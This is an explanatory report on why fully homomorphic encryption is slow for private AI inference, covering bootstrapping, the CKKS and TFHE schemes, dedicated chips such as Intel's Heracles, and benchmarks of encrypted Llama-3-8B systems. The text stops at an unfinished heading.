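# The computational overhead of fully homomorphic encryption for private AI

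## How computing on encrypted data works and why it is slow

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer carry out any computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a cloud server normally has to decrypt the data before computing on it. Anyone who sends a medical question to a chatbot therefore has to trust the company that runs the server and hope that nobody has broken into it. With FHE, the user encrypts the question before sending it. The server computes on the encrypted form, or ciphertext, and returns an encrypted answer. Only the user has the secret key needed to turn that answer into readable data, or plaintext.

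Cryptographers first suggested computing on encrypted data in 1978, according to *HEAAN Demystified* (2020), an analysis of one FHE library. For three decades, they could perform only some operations this way. RSA, for example, allows ciphertexts to be multiplied but not added, while the Paillier scheme allows addition but not multiplication. Craig Gentry's 2009 construction was the first to allow both in any combination. In the early days of FHE, a single multiplication took about half an hour, according to *HECO* (2022), a paper on a compiler for FHE programs.

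People often estimate that a computation takes ten thousand to a million times as long under FHE as it does on plaintext. This ratio is called the overhead, and much of it comes from noise, a small random error that every ciphertext has to contain.

### A toy example

Suppose the secret key is the number 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 1000, so only the last three digits count. To encrypt a digit, the user multiplies it by a scale of 100, picks a random number a, and adds 7 × a and a little noise. The ciphertext is the pair (a, total). With a = 31 and noise 3, the digit 2 becomes 200 + 217 + 3 = 420, so its ciphertext is (31, 420). With a = 50 and noise −2, the digit 3 becomes (50, 648). This example is insecure because an attacker could try every key up to 999, but real schemes decrypt by essentially the same formula.

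A server without the key can still add the two pairs, part by part. It gets (81, 1068), which is (81, 68) modulo 1000. The user computes 68 − 81 × 7 = −499, which is 501 modulo 1000. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 500, which stands for 5, the correct answer. The extra 1 in 501 is the sum of the two noises.

Without noise, anyone who knew the contents of a few ciphertexts could solve for the key with school algebra. Noise makes that problem, which cryptographers call learning with errors, hard to solve, provided the key consists of thousands of numbers rather than one. But the noise has to stay small. In the toy example, the answer rounds to the wrong digit once the noise passes 50.

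Addition only adds the noises together. Multiplication increases the noise more because it multiplies each noise by the other number. Before rounding, the two ciphertexts above decrypt to 203 and 298. Their product is 60,494, which is the correct answer, 6, at a scale of 10,000, plus a noise of 494. Holding this product requires a larger modulus, say a million. The server divides by 100 to return to the old scale, which leaves 6 with a noise of about 5, compared with 1 for the sum. The division also cuts the modulus from a million to ten thousand, and one more multiplication would overflow it. Real schemes start with a modulus large enough for a fixed number of multiplications in a row, which practitioners count in levels.

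Gentry got past this limit with bootstrapping. The user gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption. In the toy example, the server would compute 68 − 81 × 7 and do the rounding without ever seeing the 7. The result is a new encryption of 5 whose noise depends only on the bootstrapping, no longer on the earlier operations.

### CKKS and TFHE

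Most encrypted neural networks use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic named after its inventors (Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song). CKKS packs a long vector of numbers into the "slots" of a single ciphertext, so each addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. Unlike the toy scheme, it does not round the noise away. The noise stays in the last digits of the result, much like rounding error in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and neural networks tolerate it fairly well. A CKKS computation runs out of modulus, so bootstrapping restores the modulus rather than reducing the noise. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that bootstrapping even adds a little error.

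TFHE, the main alternative, works on small values one at a time. It bootstraps at nearly every operation, but each bootstrapping is quick and can also apply any lookup table to the value. This allows exact comparisons, which CKKS can only approximate. TFHE is slow at bulk arithmetic. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a comparison of FHE methods, reports that one multiplication of two 16-bit integers takes up to 30 seconds when every bit has its own ciphertext. A computation can switch between the two kinds of scheme partway through, but the same paper reports a time of 162.7 seconds for 8-bit inputs. A large language model needs billions of multiplications for every token (a unit of text, about a short word), so developers of encrypted language models have mostly chosen CKKS.

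### Where the cost comes from

A real ciphertext consists of two polynomials, where the toy version had two numbers. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a CKKS system for language models, uses polynomials with 2^16 = 65,536 coefficients, 32,768 slots and a 1,763-bit modulus. Two such polynomials take up about 29 MB. The 32,768 numbers inside would take up about 66 KB in 16-bit form, so the ciphertext is about 440 times larger.

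This is an upper bound, because the primes that Yu and colleagues list for the ciphertext's levels, one of 53 bits and 28 of 41, make a modulus of only about 1,201 bits. The rest is almost certainly extra modulus for key switching, an operation that works on ciphertexts with separate key material. If so, a full ciphertext takes closer to 20 MB, or 300 times the plain size, and it shrinks as multiplications use up the levels. In practice the slots are often not full, which raises the ratio. For example, the vector that Llama-3-8B passes from layer to layer has 4,096 numbers, which fill only an eighth of the slots.

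The model's weights also take up more memory, even though the server holds them unencrypted, because it must encode them as polynomials before multiplying ciphertexts by them. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) put the memory for encrypted inference with Llama3-8B at 112 TB before compression, compared with about 16 GB for the plain weights at 16 bits each.

Multiplying two polynomials of this length term by term would take over four billion multiplications for each prime in the modulus. The number-theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the fast Fourier transform for integers modulo a prime, avoids this by converting the polynomials into a form in which they multiply entry by entry. The transform has 16 stages of 32,768 small steps, each with a modular multiplication, and the software runs it separately for each prime. With 29 primes, transforming one polynomial once takes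 about 15 million steps.

In *FHECore*, Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues (2026) profiled four CKKS workloads on an NVIDIA A100 GPU and found that forward and inverse transforms took 66% of the run time. Base conversion, which re-expresses numbers in terms of a different set of primes, took another 12.6%. GPU makers have tuned their chips for the 8-bit and 4-bit numbers used in machine learning, but FHE needs modular arithmetic on wide integers, so GPUs run the encrypted model far less efficiently than the plaintext one.

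Loading data from memory can limit speed more than arithmetic does. *SoK: Fully Homomorphic Encryption Accelerators* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a chip with 40,960 multipliers that could finish the multiplications for one step of bootstrapping in 0.18 milliseconds, but loading the data for that step from very fast memory would take 2.1 milliseconds.

Key switching takes up most of the computation in CKKS. In the toy example, the product of (420 − 31s) and (648 − 50s), where s is the secret key, contains a term in s², so the resulting ciphertext has three parts and the ordinary decryption formula no longer fits it. Rotation, which shifts all the numbers along by some number of slots, causes a similar problem because it scrambles the key along with the data. In either case, key switching turns the result back into an ordinary ciphertext under the original key. To do this,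 the server needs evaluation keys, public material that the user generates and uploads. One such key can reach 60 MiB in the design described in *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026), and each rotation distance needs its own. Jayashankar and colleagues put the full set for machine learning at 10 to 50 GB.

Neural networks need many rotations because the server can combine numbers in different slots only by first moving them into the same slot. The standard way to multiply an encrypted vector by a matrix is to use one diagonal of the matrix at a time and rotate in between. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this takes 4,095 rotations. Yu and colleagues count 252 with a well-known grouping trick and 52 with their own packing. On a server CPU, with 13 levels left in the ciphertext, their packing cuts the multiplication time from 114 seconds to 4.3. With one level left, it takes 0.6 seconds because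 the ciphertext is much smaller.

Bootstrapping consists largely of the same operations, in bulk. Kim and colleagues describe four steps for CKKS:

1. The server raises the modulus of the exhausted ciphertext, which leaves unwanted multiples of the old modulus in the data.
2. A large linear transform moves the polynomial's coefficients into the slots, where the server can compute on them.
3. A polynomial that approximates the modulo function removes the unwanted multiples.
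4. A second linear transform moves the numbers back.

These steps themselves use levels. In Cachemir's settings they take 15 of the 28, leaving 13 for the model, so more than half of the levels that make the ciphertexts so large are there for bootstrapping. *Does Fully Homomorphic Encryption Need Compute Acceleration?* (2021) reports that one bootstrapping often requires more than 100 times as much computation as an encrypted addition or multiplication. Bootstrapping's share of run time varies widely between programs, from 35% to 97% according to Kim and colleagues. When Yu and colleagues measured one layer of Llama-3-8B generating one token, bootstrapping took 360 of 478 seconds on a CPU and 1.78 of 3.02 seconds on a GPU.

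Encryption also adds work because the server cannot read the data, so it cannot use a value to decide what to do next. *SoK: Understanding Virtual Machines over Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Bian, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 125 works, treats this as the fundamental constraint on encrypted programs. To choose between A and B, the server has to compute both and combine them as c × A + (1 − c) × B, where c is an encrypted 0 or 1. A loop has to run as long as its longest possible case, and a search has to touch every record. This adds little work for a plain transformer, which does the same arithmetic for every input anyway. It would add more for a mixture-of-experts model, which saves work by running only the parts of the network that a token needs. If the choice of parts depends on encrypted data, the server has to run them all.

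CKKS also cannot apply a function that does not reduce to additions and multiplications. Softmax, which turns a transformer's attention scores into weights that sum to one, needs exponentials and a division, and CKKS has neither. Fan and colleagues replace such functions with polynomials that are accurate over a chosen interval. By the standard bound they use, the polynomial degree that suffices grows in proportion to the length of the interval. A few unusually large values inside the model can therefore require a higher-degree polynomial for every slot, which takes more multiplications, levels and bootstrapping. If the interval is too narrow, an input may fall outside it, where the polynomial may be inaccurate.

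### Three measures of overhead

An overhead figure can measure at least three things. The first is the time a user waits for one request. The second is hardware-time per result, which is the length of a test run multiplied by the number of chips or processor threads used, divided by the number of results it produces. The third is the cost per result in normal service, when many users share the hardware.

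The overheads of encryption in waiting time, hardware-time and money can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain model answers a single request in one second on one GPU, and an encrypted version takes 1,000 seconds on eight such GPUs. The user waits 1,000 times as long, and the encrypted run uses 8,000 times as much GPU time. In normal service, the plain GPU might answer a hundred users together in that same second, which would cut the cost of each answer to a hundredth. If the encrypted version cannot share its GPUs in this way, each of its answers costs 800,000 times as much. An encrypted service has less scope for such sharing because each user's data is encrypted under a different key. The server therefore cannot pack two users' data into one ciphertext, and it has to store and load evaluation keys for each user.

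Kim and colleagues report that encrypted image classification on their proposed chip takes only 4.74 to 31.6 times as long as plaintext classification on one CPU thread. This is a fair comparison of waiting times, but the chip is large and dedicated while the baseline is a single thread, so the overhead in hardware-time must be much higher.

A speedup over earlier FHE is different from all of these measures. Yu and colleagues report that Cachemir is 48.83 times faster than MOAI, but both systems compute on encrypted data, so the figure doesn't measure how much slower Cachemir is than computing on plaintext.

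### The source of "four to six orders of magnitude"

Early measurements were well above this range. *Data Protection* (2015), a technical report, tested FHE on the AES cipher. Processing one block took 1 to 5 minutes under FHE on an Intel Xeon, while a PC could process almost a million blocks per second without FHE. FHE was therefore between 60 million and 300 million times slower. By 2020, *HEAAN Demystified* reported that FHE increased execution time by a factor of hundreds to tens of thousands.

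The million at the top of the popular range matches an estimate from DARPA, the US defence research agency. When DARPA (2021) named four teams to build FHE chips in March 2021, its programme manager, Tom Rondeau, said that computing under FHE was "about a million times slower" than on plaintext. He did not tie the figure to a particular computation. In the same announcement he said that a millisecond's work on a laptop would take weeks on a server under FHE, a slowdown of more than a billion times, so the million is best taken as a round number. DARPA's *Building Hardware to Enable Continuous Data Protections* (2020) set a target for the chips of coming within one order of magnitude of plaintext speed.

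*HECO* (2022) put the overhead at seven orders of magnitude by comparing one encrypted multiplication, which takes a few milliseconds, with one multiplication on a modern CPU. This comparison leaves out packing. If the ciphertext has 8,192 full slots, the server performs 8,192 multiplications in the same time, and the overhead per number falls to roughly 1,200 times. *TREBUCHET* (2023), a USC Viterbi article about a planned FHE processor, put the overhead at roughly 100,000 times, measured in the amount of computation rather than time.

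More recent figures fall in the lower and middle part of the range. Daksha and colleagues cite a slowdown of two to five orders of magnitude for even simple functions. The most clearly documented comparison comes from Kim and colleagues. It covers four small image classifiers, run encrypted on one CPU thread with an FHE framework called Orion and unencrypted on one thread of a different Xeon processor. ResNet-18 took 1,447 seconds encrypted and 45.6 milliseconds unencrypted, a ratio of about 32,000. MobileNet took 892 seconds and 3.12 milliseconds, a ratio of about 286,000. Because every run used a single thread, these ratios apply to both the time per request and the total processor time, though the difference between the two processors also affects them. None of these sources measured the cost in money when many users share hardware.

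## How far better schemes and dedicated chips have cut the cost

The overheads of 32,000 and 286,000 that Kim and colleagues measured remain after about fifteen years of fast progress. Bootstrapping times show that progress best, because bootstrapping was the slowest step from the start and researchers have published times for it throughout. These times show speedups over earlier FHE, not overheads relative to unencrypted computation.

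### Bootstrapping times since 2010

Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren implemented part of a scheme like Gentry's in 2010 but could not get the bootstrapping to work. Later that year, *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (Gentry and Halevi, 2010) described a version that could bootstrap. On a machine with one processor and a large memory, one bootstrapping took 30 seconds in the "small" setting and 30 minutes in the "large" one, which is more secure. Each ciphertext held a single bit. Gentry and Halevi also cut the time to generate a key from hours or days to seconds or minutes.

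By 2014, bootstrapping in HElib, a library by Shai Halevi and Victor Shoup, took about six minutes. Ducas and Micciancio then presented a method that took about half a second on a personal computer, about 700 times faster, but it refreshed only one bit. HElib used packing, and one of its published tests refreshed 1,024 elements of 16 bits each, which comes to about 22 milliseconds per bit. Ducas and Micciancio's method therefore took over 20 times as long per bit.

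TFHE developed from this second approach. *Faster fully homomorphic encryption* (Chillotti, Gama and colleagues, 2017) reported a bootstrapping time below 0.1 seconds, again for one bit. In 2025 Zama, the French developer of the TFHE-rs library, announced a time below one millisecond for values of about four bits on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. According to *Scytale* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026), the usual form of TFHE bootstrapping can still only apply lookup tables with inputs of 3 or 4 bits. A program therefore has to split a 16-bit number into at least four pieces and carry digits between them.

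CKKS followed the packed approach. Jayashankar and colleagues report a CKKS bootstrapping in 7.5 milliseconds, the first below 10 milliseconds on GPUs. If all 32,768 slots in the ciphertext are full, this is 0.23 microseconds per value. TFHE can refresh a single value sooner, but CKKS can refresh a full ciphertext in perhaps a four-thousandth of the time per value. When only 4,096 slots are in use, as with a single Llama-3-8B vector, the CKKS time rises to 1.8 microseconds per value.

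Some newer methods apply a lookup table to every slot of a packed ciphertext while bootstrapping it. The fastest of these for bulk work takes about one minute for a 9-bit table and ten minutes for a 12-bit one, according to *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. When all 32,768 slots are full, this works out to about 2 and 18 milliseconds per value, for tables much larger than TFHE usually handles.

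Differences in security level complicate all these comparisons. Current libraries normally target 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack should take about 2^128 steps. The HElib test targeted roughly 80 bits, so the raw times understate the progress since then.

Ordinary software work adds smaller gains. In September 2026, the European research project AERO (2026) announced a library that speeds up the basic arithmetic of FHE on Arm server processors by a factor of about 1.5. Programs that use Microsoft's SEAL library can benefit without code changes.

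### What each scheme is good at

Bootstrapping times alone do not determine which scheme needs the least computation for a task. Xue, Xin and colleagues (2026) compared ten approaches in *SoK: Can Fully Homomorphic Encryption Support General AI Computation?* and picked three that can mix arithmetic with exact comparisons in any order, without help from the user partway through. The first is TFHE. The second, scheme switching, does arithmetic in a packed scheme and comparisons in a TFHE-like one. The third, encoding switching, stays in a packed scheme for exact integers and converts between two encodings, one suited to arithmetic and the other to comparisons.

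*Measuring Computational Universality*, the 2025 preprint of this survey, reports timings for all three, with each library running on one processor core. In a test that did arithmetic followed by a comparison on 16-bit inputs, encoding switching took 46.9 seconds, 14 times faster than TFHE and 25 times faster than scheme switching.

Whether encoding switching is faster than TFHE depends largely on how well the task fits packing. One application was finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, with 8-bit distances. For 16 points, TFHE took 13.3 seconds and encoding switching took 17.3, but for 128 points, TFHE took 4,933 seconds and encoding switching took 632. The number of comparisons grows with the cube of the number of points, and TFHE has to do them one at a time. A packed scheme can compare a whole row at once, so its work grows only with the square.

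Sorting gave the opposite result. TFHE sorted eight encrypted numbers in 54.4 seconds, compared with 645 seconds for encoding switching and 7,062 seconds for scheme switching. The sorting method could not use packing, and scheme switching had to convert the data back and forth for every comparison.

The slowdown relative to plaintext varies just as much. A single core can sort eight unencrypted numbers in well under a microsecond, so even TFHE takes more than 50 million times as long. The 128-point network needs about two million additions and comparisons, which should take one core a couple of milliseconds on unencrypted data, so encoding switching takes roughly 300,000 times as long. Both figures are rough, but they show why no single overhead can describe FHE, even on one processor with one set of libraries. Bian and colleagues tested eight basic instructions and two complete programs,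 and likewise found that packed, unpacked and hybrid systems differ in both usefulness and speed.

CKKS is not among the three finalists because its comparisons are approximate, which makes it unsuitable for work such as genomics or finance, where small errors matter. The survey's timings are therefore less relevant to running a language model than to exact steps around it, such as sorting the documents a search finds for the model to read.

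### Has FHE become seven times faster every year?

According to the abstract of a 2026 Real World Crypto talk, *Real-Time FHE Applications and the Era of Encrypted AI*, FHE has become seven times faster each year since the first implementation in 2011, even without custom hardware. At that rate, FHE would become about 17,000 times faster in five years and 4.7 trillion times faster in fifteen. The abstract does not tie the claim to any particular operation.

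The 4.7-trillion-fold speedup cannot refer to the time for one bootstrapping, because dividing half an hour by 4.7 trillion gives 0.4 nanoseconds, about one tick of a processor's clock. Other measures come closer to that figure. The table compares Gentry and Halevi's 30 minutes with the 7.5 milliseconds that Jayashankar and colleagues report. It assumes that the modern ciphertext has 32,768 full slots, that each value carries 16 useful bits, and that 13 multiplications in a row can follow each bootstrapping, as in Cachemir.

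| What counts as speed | 2010 | Recent | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per bootstrapping | 30 minutes | 7.5 milliseconds | 240,000 times | 2.3 times |
| Time per packed value | 30 minutes | 0.23 microseconds | 8 billion times | 4.6 times |
| Time per bit | 30 minutes | 14 nanoseconds | 130 billion times | 5.5 times |
| Time per bit and per multiplication | 30 minutes | 1.1 nanoseconds | 1.6 trillion times | 6.5 times |

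A rate of about sevenfold a year is plausible for bulk throughput if we count every slot, bit and multiplication and start from the slowest setting of 2010. Starting from the 30-second setting instead lowers the rate in the last row to about fivefold a year and the rate in the first row to 1.7. The recent figure also comes from GPUs and the old one from a single ordinary processor, so the gain in hardware time or money is smaller.

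A user waiting for one answer gets much less than this. The overhead figures also don't fit well with sevenfold yearly growth in recent years. Five years at that rate would have cut DARPA's 2021 overhead figure from a million to about 60, yet the overheads that Kim and colleagues measured on single CPU threads are hundreds to thousands of times higher than that. A well-tuned GPU program might do better, but it seems unlikely to close a gap that large.

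### DARPA's programme and Intel's Heracles

Duality Technologies, Galois, SRI International and Intel led the four teams in DPRIVE, DARPA's chip programme. Intel worked with Microsoft, which planned to help bring the technology into commercial use. According to the companies' announcement, reproduced by TechPowerUp, the plan was to design and verify the basic circuits first, then combine them into a complete chip with its own software.

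Intel showed its Heracles chip at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2026. It cannot run an operating system or ordinary programs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* describes a liquid-cooled card that plugs into a standard server and draws up to 176 watts. The chip supports CKKS and the two main packed schemes for exact integers, BGV and BFV.

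Heracles has 64 compute cores in an eight-by-eight grid. Each core has 128 lanes that do modular arithmetic in parallel, for a total of 8,192 lanes. At 1.2 GHz, they can do about 9.8 trillion modular operations per second, which matches Intel's stated peak. Intel also quotes a peak of 29.5 trillion for butterflies, the small steps that make up a number-theoretic transform. This figure is three times as high, presumably because each butterfly consists of a multiplication, an addition and a subtraction.

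Each lane works on 32-bit numbers, smaller than the word sizes DARPA had expected the teams to explore, which ranged from 64 bits to thousands of bits. Small multipliers take up less space, so more of them fit on the chip. But a large modulus then has to be split into more primes. The 1,201-bit modulus implied by Cachemir's settings would need at least 38 primes of 32 bits instead of 29 larger ones.

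Heracles can do arithmetic so quickly that the main difficulty is keeping its lanes supplied with data. The chip has 48 GB of high-bandwidth memory in two stacks and 64 MB of on-chip working memory. A transform of 15 million butterflies, the size needed for one of Cachemir's polynomials, would keep all the lanes busy for only about 1.5 microseconds. Loading a 60 MiB evaluation key takes about 38 microseconds at the top speed of this type of memory, about 1.6 TB per second for two stacks. The lanes could do 25 such transforms in that time. The key would also fill nearly all of the working memory, so programs for Heracles have to use each key as often as possible once it is on the chip.

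### What the Heracles speedups measure

Intel found its Heracles chip to be 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon W7-3455 on seven operations common in FHE programs. In a demonstration that IEEE Spectrum reported, a voter's encrypted query to check that a ballot had been registered took 15 milliseconds on a Xeon and 14 microseconds on Heracles. At those speeds, 100 million queries run one after another would take 17 days on the Xeon and 23 minutes on Heracles.

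These figures compare FHE on the chip with FHE on a Xeon, so they don't measure FHE's overhead over unencrypted computation. They may also overstate the chip's advantage somewhat. Twenty-four cores at 2.5 GHz, each handling eight 64-bit numbers at once, can do about 480 billion simple operations per second. Even if a modular operation takes a Xeon ten of those, Heracles's peak is only about 200 times higher, so the rest of the speedup must come from something else. The Xeon may have spent much of its time waiting for memory, or the test may not have used all 24 cores. Tom's Hardware does not specify how many cores the test used.

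Heracles would have a smaller speed advantage over a GPU. Yu and colleagues found that the bootstrapping for one layer of Llama-3-8B took about 200 times longer on a CPU than on a GPU. If the same ratio held for Intel's seven operations, Heracles would be about 5 to 27 times faster than a GPU. This is a rough estimate because the processors and programs were different. It is consistent with *Leveraging ASIC AI Chips for Homomorphic Encryption* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes GPUs as a practical platform for FHE but an order of magnitude less energy-efficient than dedicated chips. The gap in speed may be smaller. Jayashankar and colleagues report that their GPU system was as fast as CraterLake, an earlier design for a dedicated chip whose speed its designers had estimated by simulation.

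Heracles probably does not reach DARPA's target either. Dividing DARPA's figure of a millionfold overhead by Intel's speedups gives an overhead of about 180 to 930 times, while the goal was ten times. A fair test would compare the time, energy and price of running a whole program on Heracles with those of running the same program unencrypted on a comparable chip.

Large language models would also strain the 48 GB of memory on a Heracles card. One user's evaluation keys could fill it, and Jayashankar and colleagues give an uncompressed size of 112 TB for Llama3-8B, which would fill more than 2,300 cards.

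### Rival chips

Several start-ups are working on competing hardware. Niobium, an American company, is developing an FHE accelerator for Samsung's 8-nanometre process. Optalysys, in Britain, wants to carry out the transforms with light. Cornami, in California, has been designing a chip with many small reconfigurable cores.

In China, the developers of the ChainMaker blockchain platform have built a chip that computes on data as it comes out of memory, which reduces the time spent moving it. *ChainMaker Masters Key Technology for Homomorphic Encryption Chips* (Tian Ruiying, 2026) reported that the chip is more than ten times as efficient as the leading systems. According to the same article, computing on homomorphically encrypted data is more than 10,000 times slower than computing on plaintext. If the tenfold gain applied to that figure, the encrypted computation would still be about 1,000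 times slower, but the article doesn't say which systems or programs the developers used for the comparison.

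## Running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on encrypted prompts

The published encrypted versions of Llama, Meta's family of models with downloadable weights, all use GPUs because the chips described above are not yet running language models. Llama-3-8B is small by current standards, but it has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base, which earlier systems such as THOR and MOAI ran. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the vector of 4,096 numbers that represents each token, and encrypts the vectors. The server then passes the encrypted vectors through the model's 32 layers.

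### What each part of a layer costs

Fan and colleagues published a detailed breakdown for their system, Themis. They first adapted THOR's packing to Llama-3-8B as a baseline, then designed their own. These are their times in seconds for one middle layer, with a 128-token prompt on one NVIDIA H100 GPU:

| Step | THOR-style baseline | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the weights, including the SiLU function | 38.37 | 5.65 |
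| Attention, including softmax | 11.70 | 1.40 |
| Normalisation | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Bootstrapping | 5.10 | 2.30 |
| Rearranging data and other work | 5.48 | 1.28 |
| Total | 60.87 | 11.12 |

Multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted weight is one of the faster operations in CKKS because it needs no key switching. It still takes the most time here because each layer has about 218 million weights. In the baseline, most of that time went to preparing the weights. When Fan and colleagues profiled the baseline's matrix multiplications separately, packing the weights and encoding them as polynomials took 28.0 of 44.1 seconds, and the multiplications themselves took 3.8. The THOR-style layout tied each encoded polynomial to one particular place in the data, so a layer needed 425,984 of them and the server could rarely reuse one. Encoding them all in advance would take far more memory than a GPU has.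 Themis arranges the data so that the server can use the same encoded weights for several ciphertexts. In a test on the first layer, this cut packing and encoding from 30.3 seconds to 1.1.

Attention compares each token with the tokens before it by multiplying encrypted numbers together. Every product therefore needs key switching, and the server also has to rotate the encrypted numbers to align them. Rotations took 3.9 of the 4.9 seconds that the baseline spent on comparing tokens. Themis produces the attention scores in the order that softmax needs, and softmax produces its results in the order that the next multiplication needs. On the first layer, the time for the comparison step fell from 9.9 seconds to 0.34 seconds.

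Themis computes the exponentials in softmax with a method by Cho and co-workers that first shrinks the scores, usually by a factor of four, so that a low-degree polynomial can approximate them. The server then undoes the shrinking in rounds. In each round it squares every attention weight and divides by the sum of the squares, which has the same effect as doubling the original scores. For example, scores of 0 and 1 give weights of 0.269 and 0.731. Their squares are 0.072 and 0.534, and dividing by the sum gives 0.119 and 0.881, the correct weights for scores of 0 and 2. Most layers need two rounds, but the last needs five.

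The division is the difficult step because it requires a high-degree polynomial. But each row of scores has only one sum, so the server can collect the sums in a small separate ciphertext and do the heavy computation, including the bootstrapping, only on that ciphertext.

In the fastest configuration, evaluating all the polynomials for softmax, normalisation and SiLU takes about 0.3 of the 11.1 seconds. The bootstrapping that these polynomials make necessary takes longer.

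Themis uses two techniques from Park and co-workers to keep the inputs of these polynomials within a narrow range. The first few tokens of any text tend to produce extremely large values, so the server puts a fixed public prefix before the prompt and computes its effects in advance, unencrypted. A few of the 4,096 positions in each vector also tend to hold large values for every token. Rotating the vector in the geometric sense spreads these values out, so that (8, 0, 0, 0), for example, can become (4, 4, 4, 4). The rotation can be multiplied into the weights beforehand, so it adds almost nothing to the encrypted computation.

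Fan and colleagues set each polynomial's range from sample texts and added a 20% margin. An unusual prompt could still produce values outside that range, and the server cannot detect when this happens.

### Reading a 128-token prompt

Themis takes 366.4 seconds to run a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers on one H100, about 4.5 times faster than the earlier FHE baseline, which takes 1,651.9 seconds. Fan and colleagues did not time the unencrypted model, but its running time can be roughly estimated.

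The model does about two operations per weight for every token, or 2 × 10^12 for the prompt. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the arithmetic takes at least 2 milliseconds, and perhaps twice that in practice. The GPU also has to read 16 GB of weights from memory at 3.35 TB per second, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. A realistic total is 5 to 10 milliseconds. By this estimate, Themis has an overhead of about 37,000 to 73,000 times. The ratio is the same for the user's wait and for GPU time, because each version uses one GPU.

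Fan and colleagues have so far reported little evidence on the quality of the encrypted model's output. In an unencrypted test on eight short samples, replacing the functions with polynomials raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 12.67 to 12.79. Their preprint still has placeholders for the encrypted run's perplexity, although three encrypted runs on one prompt all gave the expected next token.

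*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster system than Themis. It describes a compiler that divides an FHE program among several GPUs. The team used the compiler to run their own version of Sylph, a system by Park's group whose code is not public. With 128 encrypted tokens, this version took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The overheads in the table are these times divided by the same plaintext estimate of 5 to 10 milliseconds on one GPU.

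| System | Encrypted time | Estimated overhead in waiting time | Estimated overhead in GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, one H100 | 366.4 seconds | 37,000 to 73,000 | 37,000 to 73,000 |
| TurboFHE, one H100 | 94.5 seconds | 9,500 to 19,000 | 9,500 to 19,000 |
| TurboFHE, eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | 2,500 to 5,100 | 20,000 to 40,000 |

Using eight GPUs cuts the wait by a factor of 3.7 but doubles the total GPU time, because some steps must run one after another and the GPUs spend time exchanging data.

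TurboFHE's lead over Themis probably comes more from Sylph's algorithm than from the compiler. On one RTX PRO 6000 card, the compiled version took 85.3 seconds, compared with the 116 seconds Sylph's developers reported. On eight cards, Sylph was slightly faster, at 20 seconds compared with 21.6. You et al. also compiled the Llama algorithm from Cerium, the multi-GPU system by Jayashankar et al. On one H100, it took 10.6 seconds per layer, the same as with Cerium's own software. Sylph's algorithm takes about 3 seconds per layer on the same GPU.

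The difference may come mainly from how the algorithms multiply by the weights. Fan and colleagues describe a method from Park's group that writes the data into the coefficients of the polynomials instead of the slots. This turns a large encrypted multiplication into a few ordinary matrix multiplications, for which very fast software already exists. But the server has to convert the data back to slots for the other steps, which uses up levels.

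Park's group has also reduced the computation by encrypting only part of the input. In a test with Llama-2-7B, it encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 input tokens, and the run took 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 cards. This would suit a private question about a document only if the document itself is public.

### Generating the answer

A model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, ordinary systems store a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token, in each layer, in the KV cache.

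Caching keys and values is harder under encryption because the cache grows with every token, while earlier FHE systems used packing designed for fixed-size inputs. In Cachemir, Yu and colleagues interleave the keys of many tokens in one ciphertext, so a single multiplication processes them all. They spread each value vector over several ciphertexts so that the result is already in the layout needed for the next step. The server can add a new token to either the key or the value cache with almost no extra computation. They report a speedup of 11 to 133 times over THOR's method, which has no cache.

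Llama-3-8B's cache stores 65,536 numbers per token across the model's layers, enough to fill two CKKS ciphertexts. For 500 tokens, the cache takes about 65 MB unencrypted and would take about 20 GB encrypted, at the ratio of 300 estimated earlier for full ciphertexts. Ciphertexts with few levels left are smaller.

Even with the cache, Cachemir takes just under 100 seconds on a GPU to generate each token, while Themis processes a prompt in 2.9 seconds per token. The GPUs may differ, but most of the gap comes from packing. The vectors for 128 tokens completely fill 16 ciphertexts. A single token's vector fills only an eighth of a ciphertext, but the server still has to bootstrap the whole ciphertext.

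Cachemir is roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times slower than plaintext, a lower overhead than that of Themis. The plain model has to read all 16 GB of its weights to produce a single token, so it needs 5 to 10 milliseconds on a similar GPU.

Comparisons based on a single user generating text make FHE look much better than it would in a busy service, because the plaintext GPU is mostly idle. Generating one token takes about 16 billion operations, which an H100 could finish in 0.016 milliseconds, but loading the weights from memory takes 4.8 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. A commercial service uses that idle capacity by generating tokens for many users with each pass through the weights, while an FHE server has far less idle capacity to use.

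CKKS also makes it hard to choose the next token, because the server has to find the largest of about 128,000 scores and can only approximate comparisons. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by combining CKKS with TFHE for text generation.

### Bel-0

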